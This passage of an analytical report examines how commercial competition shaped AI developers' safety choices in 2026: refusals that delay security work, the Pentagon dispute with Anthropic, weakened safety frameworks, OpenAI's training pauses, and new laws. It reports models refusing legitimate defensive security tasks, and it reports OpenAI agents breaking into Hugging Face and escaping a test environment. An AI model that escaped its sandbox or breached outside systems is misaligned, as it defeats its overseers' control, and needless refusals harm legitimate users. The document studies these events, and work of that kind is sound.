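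The quick reversal is more encouraging. OpenAI monitored user feedback, among other things, after the release, so some people may have objected once they had used the new version for longer. But the flattery here was obvious, and users might have kept rewarding a milder version for months.

### Security teams and the "safety penalty"

A refusal can hold up a business's paid work. For example, computer security teams may need a model to untangle disguised malware or explain how a piece of attack software works. In *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) uses the title phrase to mean the time defenders lose when safeguards block such work.

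Bianco's main example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by an OpenAI model under test. Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual cloud-based model, but the model refused. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and the switch delayed its response. Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models, so most other victims would have found the switch harder.

According to Bianco, the best models used to be far enough ahead to justify putting up with their refusals, but open-weight models have since closed most of the gap. A little algebra shows why that matters. Suppose a restricted model refuses a share *r* of a firm's tasks and completes a share *a* of those it accepts, while an unrestricted rival completes a share *b* of all tasks. A firm that can use only one model should keep the restricted one as long as

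(1 − r)a > b

If a restricted model succeeds on 90% of the tasks it doesn't refuse, and a rival succeeds on 60% of all tasks, the firm will tolerate refusals on up to a third of its tasks. If the rival improves to 85%, the firm will tolerate refusals on fewer than 6%.

A firm can also use both models and turn to the rival only after a refusal. Refusals then reduce the share of tasks the firm completes by r(a − b) and delay some of its work. With a refusal rate of 10% and a rival that completes 85% of tasks, the loss is only half a percentage point, so many dissatisfied customers will probably add a second model rather than abandon the first. Hugging Face did this in the emergency, and Bianco recommends that security teams either keep such a fallback or choose a model that won't refuse.

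A software engineer describes a similar switch in ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026). The engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for security weaknesses in a product. It found one with a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped it partway through. The engineer then used GLM 5.3, a newer open-weight model, to confirm the problem and fix it.

Anthropic has a cyber verification programme for customers with a legitimate need for this kind of help. The engineer says applicants wait several business days, show identity documents and give up any exemption from Anthropic's data retention, with no guarantee of approval. A bank with a permanent security team might find this a minor nuisance. But a small company with an urgent flaw to fix may not be able to wait, and a firm with trade secrets in its code may not want Anthropic to keep a copy.

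Both writers argue that attackers avoid all this because they can use open-weight models with few restrictions, and versions with the refusals removed are readily available. That is largely true, but an attacker who has to use a model months behind the frontier is also at a disadvantage. Defenders switch models too, but they mainly lose time, unlike the OxyContin users who moved to heroin.

These accounts show that some customers change models for a particular task, but not how common this is or how firms weigh safety against capability and price when choosing a main supplier. People who had no trouble with the safeguards had little reason to write about them. Bianco advises security teams to record how often their models refuse. Those records would be better evidence if firms published them alongside their decisions to stay or leave.

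### The US government as a customer

A large customer can ask for an exception to safety restrictions. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the government and outside suppliers to adapt the service to the agency's work.

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account of their dispute. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed some uses that were off limits to ordinary customers, including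 offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding to.

These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used the model. So, unlike refusals, they did not make the model less capable.

In autumn 2025 the department asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The department objected that a supplier should have no veto over military decisions. Both positions are understandable, since a manufacturer may know best where its product fails, and an army can't easily plan around a supplier's conditions.

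The surveillance limit mostly protected people who were not party to the contract. This is the externality problem again, with a government as the buyer. A limit on unreliable weapons would also protect the department's own troops, but the department had its own testers and may have thought it could judge the risk itself.

On 24 February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but told Anthropic that many of the department's other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use an emergency law to compel it to supply the model without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

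The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the department and others that relied on it. Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Within about a week, agencies including the Treasury and the State Department had moved to drop Claude.

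This looks much like the race that pessimists about competition describe, since a less restrictive rival was ready to take the contract. The department also went further than an ordinary customer, because Hegseth had told it in January to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract. A rule that applies to every supplier can protect a cautious firm from being undercut, but this one required them all to give up the same restrictions.

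### What the courts decided

The department used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Her ruling blocked the wider government ban while the case continued.

In Washington, a federal appeals court declined on 8 April to suspend the other designation. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", but called it "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They gave more weight to the military's control over its own technology during a conflict.

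In its final ruling in August, the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The department could choose another supplier, but it could not impose the broad penalties. The court also noted that Anthropic could not alter a model once the department had deployed it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

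The appeals court reached a different conclusion about the designation it reviewed, ruling 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks that the contract allowed. Anthropic would not need access to models already in use to do this, because it would also train the next one. The Pentagon could test a new model before accepting it, but tests may miss some faults.

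The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings of this kind since 2018.

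The government remained interested in Anthropic's products. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice of its designation, a senior department official emailed the company about a new contract, writing that "we are very close here". In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity. According to news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. Evidently, some buyers who object to an AI company's conditions will come back for a very capable model.

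### What Anthropic's growth can tell

The 2025 agreement was worth at most $25 million a quarter on average. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so losing the agreement would cost it about 0.15% of its sales. The ban on business with military contractors was a much greater danger, since many large American companies do some work for the Pentagon.

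Companies kept buying Claude after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. According to Fortune, Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026, just after the break, and by about 47% in the following quarter. But Lin had blocked the wider ban before the second quarter began, so these figures don't show what would have happened if Hegseth's order to contractors had stayed in force. They also don't show how many customers left because of the dispute, or how many came because they admired Anthropic's stand.

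A year earlier, Anthropic's quarterly revenue had been $1.4 billion. It grew twelvefold in that year, while the company kept its reputation for safety and lost a public fight with a major customer. This is good evidence that such a reputation does not ruin a business.

It is much weaker evidence that safety caused the growth, because customers were also buying some of the most capable models. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to see whether customers choosing between equally capable models at similar prices pick the one from the developer with the better safety reputation.

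Revenue is also a poor predictor of how long a company will keep its safeguards. In Klein and Leffler's theory, a firm keeps its promises about quality to protect future profits. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, so its commercial reason to protect its reputation depends on profits it hopes to make later. If it began to doubt that it would make those profits, it would have less to lose by cutting safety work that customers cannot see.

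## What have AI developers and governments done when safety cost time or sales?

Customers can read what an AI company has promised to do about safety, but they cannot see most of its safety work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. A safety framework lists the dangerous abilities a company will test its models for and what the company will do if it finds them. Most of these promises are voluntary, so a company can rewrite any it finds too expensive.

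### Weaker promises and shorter tests

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, rated the risk from each model as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI would release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or below, and would stop developing one that stayed at critical. The framework made no exception for what rivals might do.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has broadly similar limits. OpenAI will not release a model with High capability, such as one that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, until it has reduced the risks enough. If a model reaches the higher Critical level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

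But the new version added an exception that lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly announce that it is lowering its requirements, and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's.

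OpenAI argues that its safeguards prevent less harm once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. That makes sense for misuse, since a criminal needs only one model that will help, but less sense for loss of control, since a second badly controlled system adds to the risk of disaster. Critics read the exception as permission to weaken safeguards whenever a careless rival does. The conditions make that harder, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. Anthropic had already added a similar exception to its own policy in October 2024.

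Four days before OpenAI published the new framework, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut safety testing from months to days. OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4 but gave some less than a week with o3, a reasoning model it was about to release. People familiar with the tests blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

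Both accounts could be true, since a computer can run in an hour some tests that would take people a week. However, one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities became apparent only after two months. A tester with less than a week could easily miss such abilities.

The clearest case of a developer weakening a safety commitment is Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, because the company itself gave competition as a reason. Anthropic had promised not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures kept the risk acceptably low. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from the stricter measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt. According to TIME, Anthropic now promises to delay development only if its leaders believe both that it is ahead of its rivals and that the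 risk of catastrophe is significant.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company replaced the old promise with regular public reports on its models' risks and a published list of safety goals.

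Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, read an early draft. He welcomed the public reports, but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment raising alarm. The new condition for delay is also hard to meet. If two developers are level and both follow this rule, neither has to slow down. Race models suggest that close competitors are under the most pressure to take risks.

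### Models that developers held back

Developers have also given up sales for safety. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and, by its own account, used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and analysts estimated that it had 100 million users within about two months. Anthropic first released Claude to the public in March 2023.

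OpenAI gained a very large lead in users, but Anthropic later brought in more revenue. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, puts Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 at over $11.5 billion and OpenAI's at $6.7 billion. Nobody can tell how much more Anthropic would have earned by releasing Claude first.

Holding a model back also does little to protect the public if others can soon build the same thing. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse. Two researchers from Brown University published their own version that August. OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

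Later restrictions have mostly been shorter or partial. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected organisations, which excluded most potential customers but still allowed it to earn money from the rest.

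OpenAI's Astra was a harder test because it was the company's next flagship. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability and would slow development until it had the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

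A written promise had slowed the release of Astra, but OpenAI had launched it by 11 September, so the delay after the first warning was at most five weeks. By then, demand for the model had strained the company's computers so badly that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

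### OpenAI's two pauses

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Smaller-scale training and tests continued, but OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold. Many Astra experiments had to wait until staff could move them to more secure systems.

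The new precautions may cost more than the pause did. OpenAI now monitors models whenever they use tools in this kind of training or in tests, starting with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as running the monitored models. If those models used half of the company's computing power, monitoring them would take another 10% of the total. Leike thought a tax of that size might be prohibitive, but monitoring training affects customers only indirectly, through higher prices or later model releases.

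After the first round of repairs, OpenAI's agents escaped a secure test environment again in September, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Competition may have led OpenAI to rush the earlier repairs, but outsiders cannot distinguish that from an honest underestimate of what the models could do.

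OpenAI later ended internet access during frontier model training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). This could limit what models learn from live websites for as long as the rule lasts, whereas a pause causes a single delay.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in mid-September that the company's shift towards safety would have a cost but be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). OpenAI says that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, but the phrase gives no indication of size. The August and September pauses lasted 25 days in total. At the usual rate of progress, a complete standstill of that length would mean forgoing a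 gain of about one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the August pause was far from complete.

Rivals made no obvious gain in sales that quarter. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, about 49% more than in the second. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47%. But the effect may come later, because Altman said the August pause would delay more distant releases, not the next ones. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue had been roughly flat for two months, though the company says it is growing rapidly. Prices, rival products and the shortage of computing power could also explain a slowdown.

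Liu reports that some commenters suspected marketing or an excuse for a disappointing training run. Outsiders cannot rule this out, and a company short of computing power has less to lose from a pause in training. But the break-in did happen, and OpenAI would have had legal and reputational reasons to stop even if it cared only about money. The two pauses are therefore better evidence that a developer will stop after a visible failure than that it will stop because of a danger it has only predicted.

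### How far behind are the rivals?

Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

OpenAI's two pauses add up to a little over a quarter of that three-month gap, and the delay to Astra was at most about two-fifths of it. An open-weight developer moving at its usual pace would not have caught up during either pause or the delay, even if OpenAI had made no progress.

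Developers of closed models are much closer to each other. OpenAI's Astra held the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index until 9 November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Eight days later, Epoch AI reported that a newer version of Astra had roughly tied it. When rivals are this close, an 11-day pause can determine who is ahead. But a lead that lasts about a week is worth less than one that lasts a year, unless customers sign long contracts in that week.

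Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition in July saying that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Less than three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had partially slowed down on its own for two weeks.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in September, while his company was still competing for first place. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control*. He expected voluntary slowdowns to become more common until developers had shared standards. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was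 acting responsibly, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

### Keeping the strongest models inside

By November the debate had moved to unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits first.

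OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. That delay came after Anthropic weakened its written promise. The company did not say how long the delay lasted or whether rivals gained from it.

One proposal is to keep the most capable models in-house and sell products that draw on their work. This would reduce the risk of misuse by customers, but it is a smaller sacrifice than stopping development, because the company loses sales but can still use the model to build the next one. As Anthropic pointed out, a model kept inside the company is not necessarily safe. Unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

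The three-month gap also limits how long companies could withhold their best models without losing customers. If companies stopped improving their public products, open-weight developers, at their present pace, would match those products in about three months. Customers could then get an equally capable model with fewer restrictions. Open-weight developers might slow down, though, if they had no newer public models to learn from. The sources Mills quoted were mostly anonymous, and neither company had committed to keeping frontier models internal.

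### Laws that bind rivals, and their gaps

Existing rules differ greatly in how far they impose the same cost on every competitor.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

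The law requires every large developer to publish a framework, but each chooses how strict to make its own. A company can therefore be penalised for breaking an ambitious promise when a rival that promised less would not be, which gives companies a reason to promise less. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or about 20 minutes of sales at OpenAI's second-quarter rate of revenue.

Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Such a rule would not have prevented the revisions by OpenAI and Anthropic, but it stops large developers from weakening their promises quietly.

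OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers legal requirements in California and the European Union (EU). A separate document, the *Preparedness Framework*, covers the company's own standards, including practices that may go beyond the law. A promise that appears only in the *Preparedness Framework* may be easier for OpenAI to change.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a common rule, because it applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, so older models have a temporary advantage.

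Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue. For a company earning $6.7 billion a quarter, the maximum fine would be about $800 million. The Act exempts many open-weight developers from some paperwork, but not those whose models pose the greatest risks.

The EU has postponed a different part of the Act, which covers "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. Those rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the revised timetable moves them to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Officials argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Critics said the delay would leave people unprotected for longer. The postponement applies to every competitor, but a company that prepared early has already spent money that its rivals can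 put off spending.

The United States government has relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (described by Gan). Each company agrees to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast a company may develop its models.

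| Measure | Who bears the cost | Who mostly escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | Large developers, each under its own framework | Developers below the revenue threshold |
| **EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models** | Developers that offer such models in the EU | Developers that stay out of the EU |
| **White House Accord** | Six companies that volunteered | Everyone else, including Amazon and all Chinese developers |

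Amazon and Moonshot, which made the two open-weight models in Raschka's comparison, have not signed. A signatory that spends months on an audit would be competing with companies that have not agreed to the same terms.

Gan thinks the accord could reduce risk but would not slow the race. If the accord's audits led every lab to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe in the paper's model would fall only from 75% to about 54%, because the labs would also move computing power from customers to making their models more capable. If there were also a common limit on capability research, the chance would be about 4%. These figures depend on Gan's pessimistic starting scenario, but they illustrate how a rule about safety work can leave the incentive to hurry in place.

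A common limit could raise competition law problems, since rivals would be agreeing to restrict what they develop. The accord's signatories already plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Gan cites a law firm's warning that this may raise antitrust concerns. The risk should be smaller for agreements about safety than about prices, but a company could still use a safety standard to shut out a smaller rival.

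OpenAI has asked for stricter shared rules. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day before the accord, argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The goal is a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI accepts that AI developers cannot yet match those industries' rigour.

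In November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, used OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to propose limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do.

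Such a limit would restrain the leading developer first, while a company three months behind could keep going until it reached the same point. The leader would have little reason to stop unless it expected the follower to stop there too. As Constantin notes, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies stayed within it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.
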